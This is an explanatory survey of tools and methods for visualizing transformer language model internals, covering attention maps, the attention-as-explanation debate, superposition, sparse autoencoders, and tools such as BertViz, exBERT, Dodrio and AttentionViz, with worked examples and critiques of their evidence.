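# Visualizing the internals of transformer language models: neurons, residual-stream directions and learned features

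## What is inside a transformer and why attention maps were not enough

Transformer language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, take text as input and assign a probability to every possible next piece of it. Anyone with a model's weights can record every number it computes, but the numbers are unlabeled, and there are billions of them for even a few words of input. Researchers in visualization and in interpretability (the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs) have therefore built interactive tools that display parts of the computation. The best-known early tools visualized attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another. Later tools display individual neurons, as well as the vectors that pass between layers and the features, sometimes millions of them, that a second network extracts from those vectors.

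### One sentence through the model

When a language model continues the text "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table learned in training. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google on which several of the later tools run, this vector has 2,304 numbers. Each of the model's 26 layers changes every token's vector but keeps its length the same. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

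The change is always an addition. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write it, leaving out some normalization, as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $f_i^l$ is what its feed-forward network adds. By the last layer, the vector for "She" is the vector from the table plus everything the 26 layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between all the layers. A layer can remove something from the stream only by adding its negative.

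Attention heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. Each layer has several, working in parallel. For "She", a head computes a query vector $q$. For "She" and each token before it, the head also computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The head compares the query with every key and turns the results into weights that are positive and sum to one:

$$\alpha_j = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

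where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The head adds up the value vectors in these proportions, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the product to the hidden state of "She". If most of the weight falls on "nurse", the vector for "She" now contains something that came from "nurse".

The feed-forward network works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons' activations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. One determines which hidden states activate the neuron, and the other is what the neuron writes into the residual stream when it is active. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as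 the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final hidden state of "She" into one score per token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities for the next token.

### What an attention map shows

Attention weights are the easiest of these numbers to draw. For each input, every head produces a square table with a row and a column for each token, and a heatmap of that table seems to show which words mattered. But BERT-Large, a version of the BERT language model that Google published in 2018, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 of these tables for each input.

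BertViz, the open-source tool that Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, introduced, has three ways of displaying them. The attention-head view prints the text in two columns and draws a line from each token to the tokens it attends to. Color identifies the head and thickness the weight. The model view shrinks every head to a thumbnail and sets the thumbnails out in a grid, layers down and heads across, so that a user can spot an unusual pattern and click on it. The neuron view takes one head apart. It shows the query vector, the key vectors and their products coordinate by coordinate, so the user can see where a large weight comes from. ("Neuron" here means a coordinate of the query or key vector, which is a different thing from the feed-forward neurons above.)

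Vig ran the doctor-and-nurse sentence through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. After "She", the model produced a continuation in which the nurse is speaking; after "He", it produced one in which the doctor is. Using BertViz, Vig found a head in which "She" attends strongly to "nurse" while "He" attends more to "doctor", and suggested that this head might be a source of gender bias in the model. The suggestion is plausible but untested, since Vig did not alter the head to see whether the continuation would change. The neuron view gave firmer evidence about another head, whose attention weights fade with distance. Its query vectors were nearly the same for every word, and a handful of coordinates accounted for most of the fading, so the head seems to rely on position and largely ignore content.

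Elhage and colleagues showed that where a head gets its information is separable from what it moves. One pair of matrices (query and key) sets the attention weights, and another pair (value and output) determines what the head reads from the source token and writes to the destination. An attention map displays only the weights, and it leaves out the feed-forward neurons.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

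In 2019, two papers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a prediction even in networks much simpler than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this mostly on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top.

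For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with one based on gradients (how much the output changes when an input changes slightly) and another based on deleting each word in turn. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for IMDb movie reviews and about 0.1 for sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball. In a simpler network that processes each word on its own before averaging, agreement rose to about 0.65 on both tasks.

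For the second test, they changed only the trained network's attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would move the output by no more than 0.01. Both methods often left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time", while an alternative set highlighted "was" and gave the same score. A reader shown the second heatmap would get a different and less plausible explanation of the same prediction. There were exceptions, such as detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words strongly indicated the positive cases and changing the attention in those cases did change the output.

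Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the second test. Jain and Wallace had chosen the attention weights separately for each text, rather than training a model to produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so we should expect many different weightings to give the same output. For Wiegreffe and Pinter, a fair test would use a whole model that consistently produces misleading weights.

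Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention by fixing the weights to be equal for all words. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset can't show whether attention explains the model's predictions. On the diabetes dataset, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then retrained the same model from eight random starting points and found that the weights varied a good deal between runs for some kinds of text, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found look less impressive.

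Then they trained the fair opponent, a model rewarded for matching the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. It worked. On IMDb this model scored 0.905, as good as the original, with an average distance of 0.615 between the two sets of weights, where the maximum is about 0.693. But the new weights turned out to be worse in another respect. Wiegreffe and Pinter handed both sets to a simple network that sees each word in isolation and has to rely on the given weights to combine them. With the original weights this network reached 0.905, with equal weights 0.863, and with the opponent's weights only 0.700. The original weights had captured something about which words matter, and the opponent's had lost it. (On a fourth dataset, about types of anemia, the opponent's weights did just as well as the original ones.)

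So the two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. They differed mainly over what an explanation has to provide. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention can offer a plausible explanation without being the only one, and they conceded that anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should hesitate, since alternatives exist. That concession matters a great deal to someone using a heatmap to find out why a model did something.

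Neither paper tested transformers, so the numbers do not carry over, but the suspected reason probably does. Jain and Wallace suggested that each hidden state may already contain information from every other word, so attention to the position of "waste" is not necessarily attention to the word itself. A transformer similarly mixes information between tokens at every layer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes later work in which whether attention explains a model's output depends heavily on the task. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models that are told not to use a certain word and sometimes use it anyway. Where the pull toward the word was strongest, the banned word in the instruction received a 0.011 share of attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and "Do not" received 0.006 both times, so an attention map could not have distinguished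 the failures from the successes.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are the obvious next thing to display. Some are easy to interpret, but more typically a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

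The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example in which two neurons represent three colors. Red has the direction $(1, 0)$, green $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$. These directions are 120 degrees apart, and every color changes the first neuron's value. The dot product of the activations with a color's direction measures that color. If only green is present, green measures 1 and red measures $-1/2$, but setting negative values to zero removes this false signal. If green and blue are both present, the activations add up to $(-1, 0)$, and green and blue each measure only $1/2$. If all three are present, the activations add up to $(0, 0)$ and every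 color measures 0.

The scheme works as long as the colors seldom appear together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that tiny networks learned it in training. They gave the networks five properties to store in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, a network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have far more room. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this generalizes to real networks.

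Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. To explain this, they consider one on-off neuron that must help predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next, where each token has its own telltale property. If the neuron fires for one property only, the average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

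Individual coordinates of the residual stream mean even less, because you could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. A tool therefore needs to display directions in that space, which researchers first have to find.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that finds directions without being told what to look for. It takes one activation vector $x$ and rebuilds it from a few entries in a long learned list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the two steps, encoder and decoder, as

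$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

For the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at one layer, $x$ has 2,304 numbers, and $f(x)$ has 16,384 in the smallest version. The function $\sigma$ sets every number below a learned threshold to zero, so that nearly all of the 16,384 are zero for any given token. Each of those that remain multiplies its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the sum of these columns, plus a constant vector, is the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. One unit of $f(x)$, together with its column, is a feature. The column is the feature's direction, and the unit's value is how strongly the feature is active on that token. (Lieberum and colleagues call it a "latent", to keep it apart from whatever properties the model itself may represent.)

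Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The formula does not measure whether a person can understand the features. The hope is that sparsity will make them understandable, and it largely seems to have done so in the small model with the confusing neuron. Bricken and colleagues split that model's 512 neurons into 4,096 features and found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

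Some SAE features never activate, and the reconstruction is never perfect, so the features miss part of what the model computes. Researchers can replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ inside the running model and measure how much worse its predictions become, but Lieberum and colleagues note that there is no agreed measure of a good SAE, and they call the technique immature.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce a very large number of features to examine. Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, contains over 400 SAEs and more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Even the smallest SAEs for the residual stream of the 2B model together have about 426,000 features across its 26 layers. A successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Language models can write a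 short description of each feature, but someone still has to find the relevant ones and check them.

### Linked views and maps

Visual analytics, a branch of visualization, combines automated analysis with interactive displays so that people can explore data too large to read and test ideas about it. Its standard technique is coordinated views, in which several displays of the same data are linked so that a selection in one changes the others. BertViz's three views were not yet linked this way, and Vig listed a unified interface as future work. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for SAE features, links six views, from a search box to a panel for changing the model's output.

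One of the linked views is often a map on which each point stands for a token, an attention head or a feature. The underlying vectors may have thousands of dimensions, so the tool has to project them onto a plane. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most and plots each vector by its position along them. Because this projection is linear, vectors that are far apart can land on the same spot. The other two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, instead try to keep neighboring vectors close together. t-SNE converts the distances between vectors into probabilities that two points are neighbors, then moves the points around the plane until the probabilities there match as closely as possible. UMAP links each vector to its nearest neighbors and lays out the resulting network, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. Both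 methods show small groups of similar items well, but the sizes of the groups and the gaps between them can mislead. Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to plot their 4,096 features and 512 from a smaller SAE on a single plane for readers to explore.

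## exBERT: reading a hidden vector through similar words in a corpus

A hidden state in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, is a list of 768 numbers that is hard to interpret directly. The model computes such a list for every word it processes, so we can look for other words with nearly the same numbers. If the fifty closest are all verbs, the vector probably has something to do with verbs. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) built *exBERT*, an interactive tool based on this idea, which came from two earlier tools that Strobelt and Gehrmann had worked on.

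### LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) visualizes recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a hidden vector at each step. The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold. The tool finds the set $S_1$ of hidden-vector coordinates that stay above the threshold for the whole phrase. It then computes a similar set $S_2$ for each of many other stretches of a large text, ranks the stretches by the number of shared coordinates $|S_1 \cap S_2|$, and prints the top 50, one per row. The user can color the words by grammatical label. For the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, although they began with different words.

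Strobelt and colleagues had also tried starting from an overview, such as a projection of all hidden vectors, but found that it revealed little on large datasets. They stated that LSTMVis cannot confirm a hypothesis, so they checked this one outside the tool. They computed $S_1$ for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labeled dataset and applied PCA, which separated the two kinds of phrase.

*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) studies translation models by searching for the nearest neighbors of whole vectors instead of counting coordinates. The tool stores the hidden states for 50,000 training sentences and shows the twenty states closest to the one the user selects, each as a sentence with the matching word highlighted. In the paper's main example, the model translated a German sentence about journeys that begin when it gets dark, but left out the word "dark". The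 neighbors of the hidden state for "dunkel" were mostly other uses of "dunkel", so the part of the network that processes the German was probably not at fault. The other views suggested that the fault was in the procedure that assembles the translation, which had never included "dark" among its candidates because "to" was slightly more probable at that point. Forcing the model to continue with "dark" produced the right translation, which confirmed this.

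### How exBERT searches

exBERT applies the nearest-neighbor search to transformers and adds the grammatical labels from LSTMVis. Someone first has to prepare a reference corpus. Labeling software marks each word's part of speech, its dependency (its role in the sentence, such as direct object of a verb) and any named entity it belongs to. BERT then processes the corpus, and the tool stores every token's hidden state at every layer. If BERT splits a word into pieces, each piece gets the label of the whole word.

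The user types a sentence and clicks on a token at some layer. exBERT compares that token's vector $u$ with every stored vector $v$ from the same layer by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose vectors have two coordinates, the selected token's vector is $(3, 4)$, and the corpus contains only "hear" at $(4, 3)$ and "the" at $(24, -10)$. For "hear", the dot product is $12 + 12 = 24$ and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$. For "the", the dot product is $72 - 40 = 32$ and the lengths are 5 and 26, so the cosine is $32/130 \approx 0.25$. Ranking by dot product would put "the" first because its vector is longer, but cosine similarity ignores length and puts "hear" first.

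exBERT prints the 50 most similar tokens in their sentences and summarizes them in two histograms. One counts the labels of the matched tokens themselves. For the other, the tool finds the token that each match attends to most and counts the labels of those. Beside all this is a drawing of the attention in the user's own sentence, in the style of BertViz.

A second kind of search uses the attention heads. At each layer, exBERT takes the output of all 12 heads for the selected token, before the output matrix mixes them, scales each head's output to length 1 and joins them into one long vector. To search by some heads only, it sets the others to zero in the query. Hoover and colleagues do not spell out the consequence, but it follows from the definition. If the user selects a set $H$ of $k$ heads, the similarity to a token in the corpus is

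$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{12k}} \sum_{i \in H} \cos(h_i, h_i')$$

where $h_i$ is head $i$'s output for the selected token and $h_i'$ its output for the corpus token. The factor in front is the same for every corpus token, so the ranking depends only on the selected heads, and each of them counts equally.

### Following a masked word through the layers

BERT learned language by filling in words hidden behind a mask token. In their main example, Hoover and colleagues took a sentence about a girl who goes to a pub "to escape the din of her city". They masked the verb "escape" and used *The Wizard of Oz* as the reference corpus. The mask token's initial vector holds no information about the missing word, so anything the search finds later must have come from the rest of the sentence.

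At layer 1, the nearest neighbors of the masked token were mostly punctuation marks and determiners such as "the". Some verbs appeared at layer 5, and verbs dominated by layer 6. Prepositions were also common in the next few layers, but at the last layer the neighbors were verbs again. BERT's top predictions for the masked word included "pass", "mar", "see", "hear" and "breathe". The histogram therefore showed that the word was likely to be a verb, but not which verb.

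The exact layer is less certain than the general progression. *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann), in the version published at a conference in July 2020, uses the same sentence but reports no sign of a verb at layer 6 and a clear one by layer 9. Numbering may explain part of the difference, because the 2019 version counts layers from 0 and the 2020 version appears to count from 1. In both versions, the verb seems to emerge somewhere in the middle of the network.

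At layer 5 of the 2019 version, a search using all the attention heads already returned mainly verbs, while the hidden state's neighbors were still mixed. This makes sense because the hidden state also contains what remains of the original mask vector.

### A direct object and a next-word head

In the same search by heads, 18 of the 50 matches attended most strongly to a direct object, as the masked verb in the test sentence does to "din". Hoover and colleagues looked for the head responsible, but no single head accounted for the pattern. They selected the six heads that attended most to "din", but these mostly picked out objects of prepositions. Heads 6 and 9 together produced the direct-object pattern, with some confusion with determiners. They concluded that the layer detects direct objects through a combination of heads.

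This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is thin. Eighteen of 50 is a minority. The matches were mainly verbs, so we would need to compare that figure with how often an ordinary verb in the novel attends most to its object, which the paper doesn't report. There are also 4,095 ways to select one or more of 12 heads, and a person who tries enough of them on one sentence will probably find a pair that looks right. A fair test would use heads 6 and 9 on new sentences.

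Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested every head of BERT-base on *Wall Street Journal* text with known grammar and did find a single head for direct objects. The word it attended to most was the correct verb for 86.8 percent of objects, while always guessing the word two places to the left was right for 40 percent. This does not conflict with the exBERT example, because in that head the object attends to its verb, while in the exBERT example the verb attends to its object.

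The clearest result in the 2019 paper concerns head 2-0 (head 0 of layer 2). Hoover and colleagues used this head to search the corpus for matches to the word "of" in "the din of her city", and in all 50 matches the head attended most to the following word. Clark and colleagues independently found five heads of this type, which put more than half of their attention on the next token, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

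The matches were also mostly prepositions like "of", and the next word was often a possessive like "her". Hoover and colleagues took this to mean that the head had learned to attend to possessives after prepositions. A simpler explanation is that the head always attends to the next word, so its output is mainly that word's value vector. If the next word is "her", the most similar outputs in the corpus will come from places where the next word resembles "her", whatever the head does elsewhere. The matches therefore show what information passed through the head for this one token, but they aren't evidence that it attends to possessives in particular.

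The 2020 version omits the 18-of-50 result and head 2-0. It adds a Wikipedia corpus and support for GPT-2. For GPT-2, the histograms describe the word after each match, because the model predicts the next word. One GPT-2 example is relevant to the dispute about attention. After "The man visited the nurse and told", the model gave "her" a probability of 90 percent and "him" 6 percent. With "doctor" instead of "nurse", "him" rose to 68 percent and "her" fell to 18 percent. The attention patterns in the last three layers looked the same for both sentences.

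### How much the neighbors can tell us

A search can only return what is in the corpus, and a single children's novel covers a small part of English. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much the choice of text can matter. They also studied BERT, but they chose examples differently, by finding the sentences that most activated individual neurons. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were about the meaning of songs, while those from a Wikipedia dataset were about events on particular dates. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

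They also included a control that exBERT lacks. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions in BERT's vector space, and only 14 percent of the sets drawn at random. Random directions did as well as neurons partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so sentences from the same region tend to have something in common. We should therefore expect a tidy exBERT histogram almost anywhere in the space, and it is weak evidence that the model represents the particular grammatical category shown.

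The size of the corpus may matter less than the range of text it covers. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of search on language models that also accept images. They compared the hidden state for each image patch with stored hidden states from about three million image captions, and had GPT-5 judge whether any of the five nearest words fit the patch. For three of the models, at least one word fit in 72 percent of patches with all the stored vectors, 67 percent with a random hundredth of them and 58 percent with a thousandth. However, the captions suited the task, and Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may have influenced the results.

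The labels also limit which patterns users can search for or see in the histograms. In the 2020 version, one head linked "she" and "her" to "Kim", but Hoover and colleagues could not search for this pattern because the corpus did not label which words refer to the same person. A histogram of parts of speech would also not show that a vector represented sarcasm or the topic of a paragraph, so a user would have to notice this while reading the 50 sentences.

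Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few "rogue" coordinates with very large values can dominate cosine similarity. If the toy vectors above had a third coordinate, with the value 60 for the selected token, 5 for "hear" and 60 for "the", the cosine for "hear" would drop from 0.96 to 0.76 and that for "the" would rise from 0.25 to 0.92, so "the" would rank first. At layer 11 of BERT, removing a single coordinate changed the similarities between random pairs of tokens so much that the new values explained under 5 percent of the variance in the old ones. The rogue coordinates mostly tracked full stops and the first position in a text. BERT's early layers did not have this problem, so exBERT's late-layer results warrant more caution than its early-layer ones.

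A simple remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, this brought the similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity in nearly every layer, with the early layers of BERT as the exception. The problem persists in newer models. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues reported that in three of the models they tested, a few stored vectors acted as hubs, meaning they were the nearest neighbors of most image patches regardless of the picture. Standardizing removed the hubs, and the share of patches with a fitting word then stayed at roughly 50 to 80 percent in all layers.

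Even a perfect similarity search would not show whether the model uses what the neighbors share. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the output. To show that BERT relies on the verb information in the middle layers, Hoover and colleagues would have had to remove it from the hidden state and see whether BERT stopped predicting verbs. Neither version of their paper includes such an experiment. In the 2020 version, they concede that 50 neighbors of one token may not reveal a head's general behavior, and they recommend statistical tests as a later step.

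Neither version reports a user study, so we do not know whether people who use exBERT reach correct conclusions. Strobelt and colleagues did track the use of LSTMVis. They counted about 19,500 page views in 300 days, but only 10 percent of users tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the introductory video. User comments led to changes in the design.

### What later tools kept

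The corpus search was the most original part of exBERT and the hardest to install. On the tool's code page, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann warn that the stored vectors can take many gigabytes, and the search works only for English. The lighter version on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, omits the search but keeps the attention view. LatentLens later reintroduced the search without grammatical labels, and it returns the matching words with their sentences.

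Browsers for neurons and SAE features also show short texts with the relevant token highlighted, but they select texts that strongly activate one neuron or feature. This avoids a weakness of exBERT's search, which compares whole hidden states and so mixes everything they represent. Two tokens may be neighbors because both are verbs, both follow "to", or both are near the end of a sentence. Instead of exBERT's histograms, these browsers often show a description written by a language model, which can cover properties that no one labeled in advance.

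## Dodrio and AttentionViz: choosing and mapping attention heads

A user of exBERT has to guess which of BERT-base's 144 attention heads to examine. Two later tools help with the choice in opposite ways. *DODRIO* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) scores every head by how well its attention matches known grammar and word meaning. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) draws a map of each head from hundreds of sentences at once, so that users can look for patterns no one has labeled.

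### Scoring a head

Dodrio's grammatical score relies on dependency grammar, in which every word in a sentence except one depends on another word. Linguists call that other word the "head", but "parent" avoids confusion with attention heads. In "A great film won", the parent of "A" and "great" is "film", and the parent of "film" is "won". Human annotators supply the correct parents, or parsing software does for unannotated text.

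Dodrio scores attention heads with a method from Clark and colleagues. The method takes the word that a given word attends to most as the head's prediction of that word's syntactic parent. Dodrio computes how often these predictions are right for each type of relation, such as subjects or determiners, and uses the highest of these accuracies as the head's syntactic score $n$.

Dodrio computes a head's semantic score $m$ by adding up the attention each token receives and taking the cosine similarity between these totals and the tokens' sentiment scores. If a dataset has no sentiment scores, the tool instead uses saliency, an estimate of how much each token contributes to the model's prediction. The importance score $c$ is the head's largest attention weight in each text, averaged over the dataset.

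Suppose the dataset consists of our one sentence, and a head produces these weights. Each row shows how one word divides its attention:

| | A | great | film | won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **great** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **film** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **won** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

"A" attends most to "great", which is wrong. "Great" attends most to "film" and "film" to "won", and both are right. The accuracy is therefore 0 for determiners, 1 for adjectives and 1 for subjects, so $n = 1$. The columns add up to 0.4, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.3. If "great" has a sentiment score of 1 and the other words 0, then

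$$m = \frac{1.0}{\sqrt{0.4^2 + 1.0^2 + 1.3^2 + 1.3^2}} \approx 0.47$$

The largest weight is 0.7, so $c = 0.7$.

The overview is a grid with one circle per head. Hue encodes $m - n$, from blue (grammar) through purple to red (meaning). Darkness encodes the larger of $m$ and $n$, and size encodes $c$. Our head would be a large, dark circle between blue and purple.

The head is darker than it should be, because it mostly attends to the next word, which happens to be the parent in two cases out of three, as the table shows. The same thing can happen with a large dataset. In the *Wall Street Journal* text that Clark and colleagues used, the parent of a particle (such as "up" in "gave up") was the word just before it 91.4 percent of the time. A head that always attended to the previous word would therefore score at least 0.91 on that text, which is higher than the accuracy of BERT's direct-object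 head, a much more interesting find. Clark and colleagues guarded against this by comparing each head's accuracy with the accuracy of always choosing the word at the best fixed position. Subtracting such a baseline would improve Dodrio's score.

Taking the maximum also makes heads look like better parsers than they are. Across all relations, the best head in BERT found the right parent for 34.5 percent of words, compared with 26.3 percent for always guessing the next word. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) also found heads that specialize in one relation but none that parses whole sentences much better than a trivial rule. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all the heads and standard word vectors, it reached 77 percent. Much of the grammatical information seems to be spread over many heads,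 and a tool that scores them one at a time can't show it.

### From the overview to a sentence

Clicking a circle loads that head into Dodrio's other views. The attention graph draws each token as a node, darker if it is more salient, and each attention weight as an arrow. The user can hide weak arrows and arrange the tokens in reading order, in a circle or by hand. The dependency view draws the grammatical relations as arcs over the same sentence, and pointing at a word highlights its links in both views. A comparison view stacks several heads under the correct arcs and marks the parents each head predicts correctly.

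Wang and colleagues tried this on a long sentence from a film review, in which "it" could refer to the film or to its genre. They picked a head that the overview marked as semantic and found that "it" attended strongly to "film", the correct reading. One sentence is weak evidence, but Clark and colleagues tested the same ability on a labeled dataset. The best head in their BERT model correctly linked 65 percent of mentions to an earlier mention of the same thing, compared with 27 percent for choosing the nearest mention.

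The overview also allows comparisons between models. For DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, all the circles were nearly the same size, and those in the later layers were pale. Wang and colleagues suggested that these layers might have learned something other than word meaning and grammar, and proposed testing this quantitatively. They also took the equal sizes to mean that every head is important. This is doubtful, because a large circle only shows that a head attends strongly to something. For example, in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half the attention goes to a marker that separates two texts, but Clark and colleagues estimated that changing this attention would barely affect the output. They suspect that heads attend to the marker when their usual function doesn't apply.

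Dodrio offers a gradient-based importance score as an alternative, and evidence from newer models favors such measures. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports no significant correlation, in several models that accept images, between how much a head attends to the image and how much it contributes to the answer.

### Do the high-scoring heads matter?

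A head could track grammar perfectly and still have little influence on what the model predicts. Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested this in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* on four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. After "The woman by the window is", "amused" fits the subject and "dusty" fits the window. Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to "window" at the verb, and did the same with 47 similar sentences.

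They measured the result on a scale where 1 means that the model predicts as if the subject were the only noun, and 0 means that it predicts as if the other noun were the only one. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. They also redirected random sets of four other heads and resampled the results 100,000 times. The random heads had the larger effect in 12 percent of the samples when judged by word pairs such as "amused" and "dusty", which is too often to conclude that the syntax heads are special. They had the larger effect in 3.5 percent when judged by the probabilities of all possible next words, just under the usual threshold of 5 percent.

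The test covers one small model and one sentence structure. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model may hold the same information elsewhere. If so, a dark blue circle in Dodrio would mark a head whose removal would have little effect.

Other models seem to have single heads that strongly affect grammar. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes a search for them by patching, which means copying a head's activations from one run of the model into another. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, one head in a particular layer had up to three to five times the average head's influence on the syntax of a translation. The search measured effects on the output, so it didn't require a head's attention to match annotated syntactic parents.

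### One space for queries and keys

AttentionViz plots query and key vectors instead of using grammatical labels. It uses these vectors because an attention weight depends on the dot product of one token's query and another's key. For each head, Yeh and colleagues computed the queries and keys of every token in 200 sentences, about 10,000 vectors of 64 numbers each, and projected them all onto one plane with t-SNE, UMAP or PCA. Queries are green and keys are pink. Ideally, a green point would lie close to a pink one whenever that query attends strongly to that key.

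The raw vectors don't behave this way, because queries and keys often form two separate clouds. AttentionViz fixes this by adding the same vector $v$ to every key:

$$q \cdot (k_j + v) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot v$$

The extra term is the same for every key $j$, and softmax ignores a constant added to all its inputs, so the attention weights stay the same. Suppose the query is $(1, 0)$ and the two keys are $(10, 2)$ and $(9, -2)$. The dot products are 10 and 9, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27 if we leave out the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The cosine similarities are both about 0.98, so a map based on them would place the two keys almost equally close to the query. Adding $v = (-8.5, 0)$ to each key moves their center onto the query. The keys become $(1.5, 2)$ and $(0.5, -2)$, and the dot products become 1.5 and 0.5. These still differ by 1, so the weights are unchanged, but the cosine similarities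 are now 0.60 and 0.24, and the map would place the key with more attention closer to the query.

A second problem is that in some GPT-2 heads the queries are much shorter than the keys, so they would form a tiny cluster inside a loose cloud of keys. Multiplying every query by a number $c$ and dividing every key by $c$ leaves all the dot products unchanged. For example, if queries have length 1 and keys have length 9, $c = 3$ makes both lengths 3. AttentionViz chooses the $c$ for which distances match dot products best, giving more weight to pairs that are close together.

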